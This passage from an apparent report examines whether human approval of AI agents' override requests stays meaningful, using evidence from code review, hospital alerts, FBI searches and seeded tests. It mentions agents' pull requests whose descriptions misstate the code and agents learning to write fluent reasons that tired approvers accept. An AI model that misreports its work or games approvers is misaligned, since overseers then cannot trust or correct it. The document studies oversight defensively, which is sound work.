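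The result supports approval prompts that name the danger, such as an account number that differs from the one in the contract, instead of only asking "Approve this payment?" But the participants got their instruction once, for one review. An approver who saw the same warning on every payment would probably come to notice it less. Every change in the experiment also contained flaws, so it doesn't show how often the instruction would lead people to reject good code.

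### Silent approval as volume grows

Developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

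The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

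The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Across the company, the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, but total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number with a comment rose by about two-thirds. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and to have approved the extra work without it.

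A reviewer who approves a small change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say, or may not have read it at all. The approval leaves the same record either way, as does a ruling in APPA. A company that tracked only how many changes had human approval would have missed much of the decline.

We should expect this pattern in an office that adds agents faster than supervisors. It may be worse for overrides, because a code reviewer can leave a change until the next day, while a blocked agent has to wait for an answer.

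### Reviews of AI-written code

People might also be less careful with code because a machine wrote it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) seems to support this, reporting that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub had no recorded review. But many of those came from projects that may review very little of anything, and the comparison within the same projects looks quite different.

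| | Written by AI agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| At least one person took part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Share of people's comments that gave orders to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Other comments by people, excluding automation commands, per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |

People took part about equally often, but on agents' code a larger share of their comments were instructions, such as telling an agent to fix a failing test, and a smaller share could count as evaluation. The last row still overstates evaluation because it includes remarks such as "thanks" and "looks good to me".

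Other data suggest that how much a contributor produces matters more than whether AI helped write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed changes to AI developers' public code. The rate was about 80% for changes without signs of AI use and typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that it came from a few prolific contributors whose work gets little review.

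At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people had 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

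In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of those written by people. Projects refused pull requests mainly because of circumstances such as a competing solution or the size of the change, not because of faults in the code. As with rejected plans, the 16% refusal rate therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers catch faults.

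Gong and colleagues found that reviewers accepted relatively few changes whose descriptions didn't match the code, but this is only weak evidence that reviewers notice false explanations. Of the 406 mismatched changes in the study, 234 came from GitHub Copilot, and reviewers accepted just 3.4% of those 234. Many of Copilot's descriptions announced changes that the code did not contain, which is easy to see when there is hardly any code. For the other four agents, reviewers accepted about 62% of the mismatched changes, compared with about 82% of the rest. About a quarter of the changes that the automatic score flagged as mismatched were flagged wrongly, so the acceptance rate for descriptions that were really false may be lower. Still, reviewers often approved changes with inaccurate descriptions, even though they could check the code.

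Written policies may help. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which open-source projects with policies on AI-written contributions had more disclosure of AI use and more extensive review discussion. Maintainers who adopt such a policy probably already care more about review, so the policy itself may not be the cause.

Reviewers also increasingly use models to help them read code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 13% to 23% had let AI generate review comments on its own. Most also checked whether AI comments were valid. If the supervisor reviewing an agent's override pastes the invoice into a chatbot and asks whether it looks right, the supplier's text can influence the answer. This could undo the approval screen's protection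 against that text.

### Whether reversals measure review quality

As human review fell at the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same project than with a new feature.

He and colleagues conclude from this only that quality did not suddenly drop. They note that reversals miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, and that a growing volume of changes dilutes the share reversed. The lost reviews may have contributed little, or the AI reviewers may have replaced them.

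A reversal also requires someone to notice the fault. Let d be the share of submitted changes with a serious fault, c the reviewers' catch rate, and v the chance that someone later notices a fault that got through and undoes the change. Then the share of changes that someone reverses is roughly

r = d(1 − c)v.

Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, reviewers catch half of the faults, and developers later notice and undo half of the rest. Then r is 4% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1%. Now suppose the catch rate falls to 25% and v falls from a half to a third because fewer people know the code. Then r is 4% × 0.75 × 0.33, which is still about 1%, even though the share of changes that are faulty and get through review has risen from 2% to 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the reversal rate can stay flat while review gets much worse. It could also stay flat if review got worse while the submitted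 code got better.

For an agent's overrides, v depends on who is harmed and whether they can tell. If the finance office pays a thief, the real supplier will eventually complain, so the office should find out about misdirected payments. A contractor who receives a competitor's rates has no reason to mention it, and the competitor may never find out. The office could learn something about its endorsements by counting corrected payments, but it could learn almost nothing about its declassifications from a year without complaints.

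## Evidence from security exceptions and other required reasons

If no one complains about a bad override, an organization can find it only by checking the reasons in its records. Many organizations already ask for a reason when someone wants to bypass a rule. IT departments want one before they allow a system that fails a security requirement to run. Hospital software prompts doctors for a reason when they override a drug warning, and the FBI and local police ask their staff why they are searching for a particular person. Auditors, researchers and reporters have examined many of these reasons and found that their quality varies widely.

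### How a security exception works

A security exception is permission to break a security rule for a limited time. Suppose the finance office's payment software runs only on an old operating system that no longer gets security updates, and company policy forbids such systems. The process usually goes like this:

1. The office requests an exception and names the system and the rule.
2. It gives a reason, such as "the replacement arrives in March".
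3. It adds a compensating measure that reduces the risk in the meantime, such as disconnecting the machine from the internet.
4. A named manager accepts the remaining risk and has to answer for it.
5. The exception expires on a set date.
6. Before that date, the office either fixes the problem or applies for a renewal, and someone checks whether the reason still holds.

Companies rarely publish audits of their exceptions, but US federal agencies have to. A senior agency official signs an authorization to operate, which accepts a computer system's known risks for a set period. A plan of action lists the remaining weaknesses and the dates for fixing them. Independent auditors examine each agency's security program once a year. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025) reports that an accounting firm rated the maturity of the National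 Archives' program in six areas. An audit of a whole program can easily miss a poor reason for a single exception.

### Systems that keep running after their permission expires

An expiry date may have little effect in practice. In fiscal year 2016, parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) were running 79 unclassified systems on expired authorizations, according to an HSToday report on an audit by the department's inspector general. Federal News Network describes an audit that found 136 programs with expired authorizations, some of them secret or top secret. TechTarget quotes the inspector general's finding that parts of DHS had not managed their systems effectively since the department's creation in 2003, and had continued to run some without authorization.

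These counts show that a system often keeps running after its permission ends, but not how many of the systems were insecure. They can't be turned into rates without the total number of systems.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the records of federal employees, went further. In April 2015, its chief information officer put off all new authorizations and extended those that had expired or were about to. Federal News Network reports that OPM justified this by saying it was modernizing its systems and would have to authorize them all again afterwards. This reason did not address whether any particular system was safe to run, though it may have been a fair point about wasted paperwork. The inspector general objected and warned of extreme risk.

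OPM later rushed to issue the missing approvals in what it called a sprint. GovConWire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017) quotes the inspector general as finding that the assessors lacked enough accurate and complete information to make valid decisions about risk. Most of OPM's systems also had overdue plans of action in fiscal year 2016, according to ExecutiveGov.

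Management attention can reduce a backlog. By its own account, the Federal Emergency Management Agency had fewer expired plans of action after a year of work on them, and it set a goal of zero, HSToday reports.

Expiry dates fail here because enforcing one means switching off a system that people need. They are easier to enforce on an approval for a single agent payment. If the approval expires at 17:00, the software can refuse to pay after that. An agent's "always allow" rules are more like the federal systems. If a company made all of these rules expire on the same night, its agents would stop working in the morning, and somebody would be under pressure to renew every rule with the same reason, as OPM did.

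### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals restrict who can open a patient's record, but in an emergency a patient could die because staff lack permission. Many record systems therefore let staff "break the glass", or open a blocked record by declaring a need for it. The system logs the access for a later audit.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions. They concluded that staff used these exceptions too often and too widely for them to be considered exceptional.

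The log is much less useful when exceptions are frequent. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation study, found that a large hospital could not feasibly audit every logged exception, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. It proposed basing access on decisions about a patient's care instead of on staff members' roles. According to the study, this should lead to fewer exceptions and less time lost to unblocking records.

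The same remedy could help with agents. If the finance office releases the same kind of project total to the same contractor every month, a narrow rule that permits this release would be better than a monthly justification that nobody reads. Someone still has to review the rule from time to time.

### Reasons for overriding drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about doses and drug combinations that may harm a patient. Doctors can override a warning, and many systems prompt them for a reason. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that many studies have found frequent overrides.

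*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. The software offered a menu of eleven options and a free-text field.

| Recorded reason | Share of overridden alerts |
|---|---|
| None | 37.7% |
| "Physician approved override" | 43.3% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
| Other menu options | about 11% |
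| Free text | under 0.5% |

The most common reason only repeats that the override took place. Staff typed their own reason 13,461 times, but 68% of these entries were nonsense such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". That leaves roughly 4,300 readable explanations, or about one per thousand overrides. Some of these only cited someone's authority, such as "allowed by doctor".

A menu with more specific options produces a better-looking log, but the decisions behind it may still be bad. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides of warnings about drug interactions in primary care and judged 158 of them inappropriate. The dangers included sharp falls in blood pressure (45 cases), a toxic reaction called serotonin syndrome (34) and damage to the heart (26). The three most common reasons were:

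- "will monitor as recommended" (218 overrides),
- "will adjust dose as recommended" (84), and
- "patient has already tolerated combination" (78).

All three reasons sound responsible, and together they account for 380 of the 496 overrides. Assuming each override had a single reason, at least 42 of the inappropriate overrides must have had one of these three, even if all 116 others were inappropriate. Doctors chose "other" in 98 cases but added an explanation in only 18.

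A doctor's "Will monitor as recommended" is a promise, so a reviewer can only check it later, by looking for the test results. The patient's record may already show whether the patient has taken the combination before. A supervisor who approves an agent's payment because "I will phone the supplier tomorrow" has also made a promise, and the record needs a date by which someone will check that the call took place. It would be safer to hold the payment until that check.

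Poor reasons can still be more useful to an auditor than none. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts from a system that did not prompt doctors for reasons. Even with the patients' records, the reviewers needed a "nondecidable" category, because the right verdict could depend on what the doctor had been thinking.

### FBI searches of Section 702 data

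Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. The collection also picks up messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners. FBI employees may search the data for an American's name or phone number only if the search is meant to find foreign intelligence, specific facts suggest it will, and it is no broader than necessary. Each search resembles a declassification, because it gives an employee access to restricted data based on a reason.

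The best account of how those reasons developed is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general. From about 2016, the department's lawyers found a growing number of improper searches, many by employees who misunderstood the rules. In 2018, the court that supervises the program ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as applied, violated the law and the Constitution. The court noted that the FBI, unlike three other intelligence agencies, did not require written reasons for searches on Americans.

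The FBI then changed its procedures repeatedly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Users must give a reason, from a menu or in their own words, before they see the results |
| June 2021 | A lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more searches |
| June–August 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user opts in |
| Autumn 2021 | Users must write the reason in their own words |
| 2022 | Yearly online training begins; searches on politicians, journalists and some others need prior approval |
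| June 2023 | Careless searches lead to escalating penalties |
| September 2023 | Users must write the reason before the search runs |
| April 2024 | A law requires approval for nearly every search on an American and a Justice Department audit of every one |

The number of searches and the failure rate both fell steeply. The failure rates below are for searches that the department's lawyers reviewed. They cover calendar years 2021 and 2022 and the twelve months from April 2024, which don't exactly match the periods for the search counts.

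| Twelve months to November | Searches on Americans | Reviewed searches that failed the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | |
| 2024 | 5,518 | under 1% |

One investigation of foreign hackers accounted for most of the increase in 2021, but the total had already been 852,894 the year before.

### How much the written reason contributed

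The period from 2019 to 2021 comes closest to a test of requiring a reason without the later measures, although the FBI also introduced new guidance and training in 2019. Employees still ran improper searches on members of Congress, people arrested during protests, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An internal audit of 2,159 searches from April 2020 to March 2021 found that 18% did not meet the legal standard. The audit also covered other surveillance data, so its rate isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

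Part of the problem was the menu of justifications, which offered common scenarios, such as the person being the subject of an investigation. In September 2021, the court doubted that choosing one was the "written statement of facts" that the rules required. Batches made this worse because a single justification could cover thousands of names.

The FBI was introducing several other measures when it replaced the menu with free text. DOJ OIG considers it impossible to determine the written reason's exact effect but thinks it probably helped, because it made employees think through the standard before each search. The Forever Wars commentary *How To Deter FBI Surveillance Crime* connects the written reason with the drop in searches. The court gave a different explanation in April 2022, finding that the opt-in was the only apparent cause of the steep drop in the months after the change.

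The opt-in can also explain part of the fall in the failure rate. Before 2021, many employees searched Section 702 data by accident while looking for something in another database. They could not have had a valid reason for a search they didn't know they were making. Once the software stopped including the data by default, most of these failures disappeared, even if nobody's judgment had improved.

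Searches on foreigners need neither a written reason nor prior approval. In reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division after the 2024 law, Justice Department lawyers faulted 149 of 10,667 such searches. Of these, 64 were searches on Americans that had been mislabeled. The other 85 make up about 0.8% of the total, and a single user who was clearing out spam made half of them. The rate was similar for searches on Americans, 0.7% of which failed the legal standard. This similarity deserves little weight, because searching intelligence data for a foreigner is easier to justify and an auditor with no written reason to read may miss more bad searches. But it doesn't support the idea that written reasons caused most of the improvement.

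Written reasons helped the auditors. When auditors ask about a search on a foreigner weeks or months later, the employee may no longer remember the reason for it. One field office requires written reasons for all searches, and staff there told the inspector general that they liked having a record made at the time of the search to protect them.

When FBI employees had to write a reason only before viewing search results, some found ways to read the results without writing one. One employee labeled an American as a foreigner to avoid the form. The FBI closed these routes in 2023 by requiring the reason before the search. An agent system should likewise require the reason before it runs a call, since a form that appears afterwards can be skipped.

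### Approval, audits and penalties after 2024

In the year after the new law, Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches on Americans. This figure is higher than the 5,518 in the table mainly because it includes repeated searches for the same term. They found 127 violations, 68 of which failed the legal standard:

| Fault | Searches |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
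| Search broader than the one approved | 13 |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |

In up to 50 of the 68 cases, the lawyer may have approved a proper search, but the employee ran a different one. The approval form was separate from the search system, so nothing forced the search to match the approval. APPA's rule that a ruling covers one exact call would prevent this kind of error. Another 49 searches met the legal standard but had no prior approval, and 23 of those took place in the first two months. Only three violations were for an inadequate written reason alone.

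The FBI's deputy director at the time told the inspector general that he had read each request for a sensitive search in detail and had refused several. Another witness remembered two or three refusals. The inspector general could not examine the refusals because the FBI records only the requests it approves. A company that logs only approved overrides would likewise be unable to tell a strict approver from one who never refuses.

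Penalties were mild. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases of improper searches and found negligence in six. All six employees lost their access until they had completed more training. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official summary, says that anyone involved in a violation is immediately suspended, but DOJ OIG found that the FBI sometimes waived the suspension for harmless mistakes. Even so, employees talked about "FISA jail". Several witnesses worried that colleagues had stopped making searches they should make, though none of the witnesses who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves.

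According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), the staff of a federal privacy board reported 98.5% compliance in 2026 and raised the same worry about deterring proper searches. The decline has since stopped. Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports 7,413 queries for the twelve months to November 2025.

### Searches that the log missed

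These compliance rates cover only the searches that the FBI logged and labeled correctly. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in the main search system that let users pick a person from a list and read that person's messages. They decided that each use of the filter counted as a separate search. The system had never recorded these searches or required users to give a reason, so nobody can establish how many there were or whether they were proper. The lawyers expected that most would have met the legal standard, since they only narrowed a search the user had already made. The FBI turned the filter off in early 2025 and later restored a version that logs each use.

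The Brennan Center, which wants Congress to require warrants for such searches, argues in *FISA Section 702* (2026) that the gap undermines both the reported fall in searches for 2024 and the reported rise in compliance. The problem may not be over, since Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge of the surveillance court raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the National Security Agency and other agencies. The opinion is still secret, and EPIC, a privacy group, sued in November for its release. Masnick and Cushing report in *backdoor searches* that the law behind the program lapsed in June, but according to EPIC the court's order keeps the program running.

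The filter was an unlisted override, like a command-line tool that bypasses an agent's label checks. The lawyers have no direct access to the search system, and they have found several such features by watching employees use it.

### License-plate searches

Police across the United States use Flock Safety cameras to photograph passing cars and record their license plates. Officers can search for a plate in the records of thousands of linked camera systems. EFF, a digital-rights group, explains that the software prompts officers for a reason, a case number or both.

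In Virginia, a law that took effect in July 2025 requires police to report the specific purposes of their searches. WHRO (2026), a public broadcaster, analyzed 200,000 log entries from nearly 150 agencies over the following months and found that officers frequently gave broad or vague reasons. In Wisconsin, almost 20,000 searches had only the word "investigation" as a reason, according to the Wisconsin Examiner. One department's entries there included "f", "freddy" and "hunt". A lieutenant told the paper that these terms related to investigations, some of them still active, but would not explain them. He may be right, but someone reading the log can't tell whether an officer ran a search for an investigation or out of personal curiosity.

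The entries can also get worse over time. The Austin Chronicle's *Emails reveal improper use by APD of license plate reader program* reports that 11% of searches by Austin police in the third quarter of 2024 had no clear justification. The share rose to 16% in the next quarter and was more than 20% in one quarter of 2025.

A case number is more specific, but it helps only a reader who can open the case file. The ACLU of Oregon points out that members of the public can't realistically request the file for every case in a log. Agent records that point to evidence instead of repeating it have the same limitation.

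Flock also gives agencies a menu of standard reasons, according to *Dropdown Reasons* on the campaign site Have I Been Flocked. The FBI's experience suggests that the menu will make the log tidier but add few facts.

Outsiders have still learned a good deal from these logs. EFF found more than 80 agencies that had searched with terms that stereotype Romani people, often without mentioning any crime. In another analysis, EFF found searches unrelated to crime, logged with reasons such as "employment" and "residency verification". One Missouri sheriff's office had run six "employment" searches across 2,853 networks. The officers apparently saw no need to hide what they were doing, so their honest answers revealed practices that their agencies had allowed or overlooked.

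Someone who knows that a search is improper will enter a more plausible reason, but unusual patterns in the log can still expose them. Institute for Justice (2026) lists a Florida deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date, who was caught after reporters noticed odd patterns in the agency's audit data. According to a company announcement in Police Magazine, audits of these logs have traditionally been manual and tedious, and have begun only after a problem came to light. Flock now offers a tool that continuously looks for unusual activity. In an agent pipeline, a similar tool might flag a supervisor who approves ten new account numbers in an afternoon, whatever reasons the supervisor gives.

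### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in who reads the reasons, how soon, what happens after a bad one, and how common overrides are.

| Case | Who reads the reasons | How soon | Result of a bad reason | How common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal security exceptions | outside auditors, mostly at the level of the whole program | yearly | a critical report, while the system keeps running | every system needs an authorization |
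| Emergency access to hospital records | auditors, for a small share at most | after the access, if at all | none unless someone reads the entry | too common to count as exceptions |
| Drug alerts in the Saudi hospitals | researchers | long afterwards | the software accepts it | about 4.2 million |
| FBI searches since April 2024 | a lawyer, then two teams of auditors | before the search, and again within weeks | retraining, loss of access, a report to the court | about 9,000 a year |
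| License-plate searches | mainly reporters and campaigners | months later | usually none for a vague entry; arrest or suspension in some cases of misuse | 200,000 in a few months in Virginia |

The FBI is the only one of these organizations where specific reasons became normal, and it differs from the others on all four counts. With so few cases, it's impossible to tell which feature matters most, but low volume probably makes the other three feasible. The FBI's internal audit team for national security matters had three employees and three contractors, who reviewed every search on an American. There were about 175 of these searches a week, compared with an average of about 57,000 a week in 2021. The opt-in had to come first because a team that size could not have read the reasons for 57,000 searches a week.

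Copying only the text field would therefore be a mistake. The Saudi hospitals and many police departments have one, and much of what people enter is useless. The FBI had a required reason and some training by 2019, but its searches still failed often until it cut their number, replaced the menu, and added approvals, audits and penalties. A finance office could first replace routine overrides with narrow rules until only a few requests a week need a reason. An auditor could then check each reason against the contract or the ledger the following week.

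The FBI's experience also suggests being careful with penalties. Employees who fear the audit may stop asking for releases that the company needs. They might also copy the figures out of the ledger by hand and email them to the contractor, which would leave no label, reason or log entry.

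## Measuring whether overrides are still examined

Even if a finance office keeps override requests rare, requires a reason for each and has an auditor read the reasons, its managers will still want to know a year later whether supervisors examine the requests or simply approve them. Most approval systems can report the approval rate, but managers can learn almost nothing from it about how carefully supervisors examine requests.

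### Why the approval rate proves nothing

In this example, 20 of 10,000 requests should be refused, and approvers allow all the others. The middle three catch rates below come from Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

| Approver | Catch rate | Bad requests stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1 | 99.99% |
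| All testers | 13.6% | about 3 | 99.97% |
| Claude Code's classifier | 89% | about 18 | 99.82% |
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 20 | 99.80% |

The best and worst possible approvers differ by only 0.2 percentage points, and mistaken refusals of good requests can easily hide a difference that small. If p is the share of requests that deserve refusal, c the catch rate and f the share of good requests that the approver wrongly refuses, then

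approval rate = 1 − pc − (1 − p)f.

When bad requests are rare, f affects the result far more than c. An approver who refused 3% of requests at random would approve 97%, the same rate as Claude Code's users, and would stop fewer than one of the 20 bad requests on average.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that the Dutch data protection authority recommends starting by tracking how often people reject an algorithm's outcome. A sudden change in that rate is worth investigating because a new version of the agent may be proposing worse payments, but a steady rate is not evidence that anyone is reading the requests.

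### Seeded tests

An auditor can measure the catch rate directly with seeded tests. In each test, the auditor mixes in a request that should be refused but would do no harm if approved, then records the approver's decision. The estimate becomes more precise with more tests. If an approver refuses 45 of 50 seeded requests, the measured catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. In the example with 20 bad requests, that range corresponds to about one to four getting through.

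| Tests | Caught | 95% interval (Wilson's method) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |

A supervisor who catches 45 of 50 in one quarter and 40 of 50 in the next may not have changed at all.

Airports have long run tests like these. Software projects an image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million such tests on 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

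Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item in the covert tests. But officers overall found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the projected images. An office should likewise expect its supervisors to miss a larger share of real fraud than of test cases.

Ranking individuals takes many tests. Reliability, in this context, is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. About 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, as long as the average score stayed below 90%. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person, and that took 214 tests on average. If a set of tests has reliability r, a set k times as long has reliability

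kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

so going from 100 tests to 200 raises it from 0.7 to about 0.82.

Few offices could run that many tests. If a supervisor decided 40 requests a month and 2.9% of those requests were tests, as at the airport, the supervisor would see about one test a month and need three and a half years to reach 50. The office would have to test more often or judge only the team as a whole instead of each supervisor.

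Tests also become less informative with use. Average scores at the airport rose over the four years, which made officers harder to tell apart, and by the end it took 189 tests to reach a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues could not determine how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity with the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

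A change in test difficulty can look like a change in vigilance. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied ten fake phishing emails that a hospital system sent to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Only 1% to 2% of recipients clicked on some emails, while more than 30% clicked on others. If an office used an obvious fake in March and a subtle one in April, its catch rate would drop sharply even if its supervisors were just as vigilant. It should use the same mix of easy and hard tests each month.

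Catch rates don't carry over well from one setting to another either. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game whose players, across 40,000 plays, did far better than Anthropic's testers. Players of a game about threats are presumably looking for them, and the developer acknowledges that some of the prompts were ambiguous.

### Running the tests safely and fairly

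A seeded test of the payment approval could work like this:

1. The auditor prepares a copy of a real supplier's invoice with a different account number, which belongs to the company itself.
2. The approval system puts the request in the supervisor's queue, with the same labels and evidence as a real one.
3. The payment system rejects that account number, whatever the supervisor decides.
4. As soon as the supervisor decides, the screen reveals the test and says what was wrong.
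5. The log marks the entry as a test, so that nobody later counts it as an override.

The supplier should know about the tests too, or a conscientious supervisor's phone call will alarm them.

Supervisors should know that tests take place, as the airport's officers did, but not when. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's audit guidance, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking human reviewers. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed phishing drills, but also studies that found stress and fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends responding to missed tests with a break, a change of task or retraining. It also warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data in performance reviews. Ten tests per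 person are too few for that, because differences in scores would mostly be due to chance.

People can game the tests by warning each other or by learning to recognize the fake requests. A supervisor can also get a perfect score by refusing anything unusual, so the auditor should include some requests that look odd but deserve approval, such as a genuine change of bank with good evidence. The airport study had no usable data on false alarms, so its results could not be used to distinguish officers who were good at spotting threats from those who flagged too much.

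Tests can also lead people to miss real threats or leave them unreported. Buser and colleagues note that officers may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it was not a test. A supervisor might also mistake a real fraud for a test, refuse it and tell no one, so someone should follow up every refusal that was not part of a test.

At a few percent of the queue, seeded tests are useful mainly for measurement. They might also keep people alert, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a baggage simulation in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In the study itself, volunteers searched noisy images for letters or for fuzzy disks resembling tumors, and added test images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers then found more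 of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. There was no convincing evidence that they distinguished targets from harmless images better than pairs of independent readers with the same workload. An office could also hardly fill nearly half of its queue with seeded tests.

### Sample audits, decision times and copied reasons

In a blind re-review, a second person decides a random sample of past requests without seeing the first person's decision or reason. This uses real requests, so nobody has to invent realistic fakes, but a random sample rarely contains a bad request. If 20 of 10,000 requests are bad, a sample of 200 has only a one-in-three chance of including any. Even finding no bad approvals in a sample of 300 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, five times the rate in the example. The auditor should therefore sample more heavily from requests that involve new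 account numbers or releases to outsiders.

The second person's opinion may also be no better than the first's. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 agent actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may agree more or less than a model playing roles, but reviewers should discuss a disagreement before anyone counts it as a mistake. Colleagues can also undermine a re-review by looking up the original decision or by agreeing out of politeness.

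Checking stated reasons against facts avoids the problem of differing opinions. If a supervisor writes that they phoned the supplier at 14:05, the auditor can look for that call in the phone system. Approvers can evade this check by writing something uncheckable, such as "reviewed, looks fine", so the auditor should count such entries as failures rather than exclude them. A ten-second call would also pass, so the auditor should check the call's length too.

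Decision times can show that someone did not read a request. Most adults read around 240 words a minute, so a supervisor who approves a 600-word release in eight seconds has not read it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals hold steady, or that don't rise with the complexity of the agent's work. Quick decisions can be fine if the request is short. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to allow or refuse every action spent about eight seconds on each and still blocked more than half of the unrequested ones. Long times are weak evidence of careful review, because anyone who knows about the measure can leave the window open without reading. A forced delay is not a good remedy either. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which longer search times did not reduce misses in a difficult search.

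A supervisor who pastes the same reason for different requests may not be examining them. Software can count repeated reasons, though an honest supervisor will also repeat one when the same situation recurs. The count becomes useless once a model writes the reasons, because the model can word "needed for task" differently each time.

An auditor could test whether the logged reasons are specific to their requests by shuffling ten reasons and asking a colleague to match them to the ten requests. If the reasons would fit any request, the colleague will get one right on average, by luck. But a model can pass this test by repeating the supplier's name and the amount from the request, so the auditor should look for a fact that the request does not contain, such as who answered the phone, and check it.

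According to Mitchell and colleagues, this could get worse if developers train an agent on which requests people approve. If tired approvers accept any fluent reason, the agent learns to write fluent reasons. Mitchell and colleagues would use approvals for training only after checking them against an independent measure of oversight, which could be the results of seeded tests.

### Fewer requests, caps and expiry dates

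Better labels can remove many requests caused only by label creep. If an office eliminates 9,000 of the good requests in the example, the share that deserve refusal rises from 0.2% to 2%, which should make the bad ones easier to notice. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, after which reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. In the simulation, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest-looking 64% of actions.

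The simulation assumes fatigue and does not measure it in people. Yan's participants were no more careful with 10 decisions than with 18, though both numbers are small. Better labels also take engineering work, and a wrong label can remove a request that someone should have seen.

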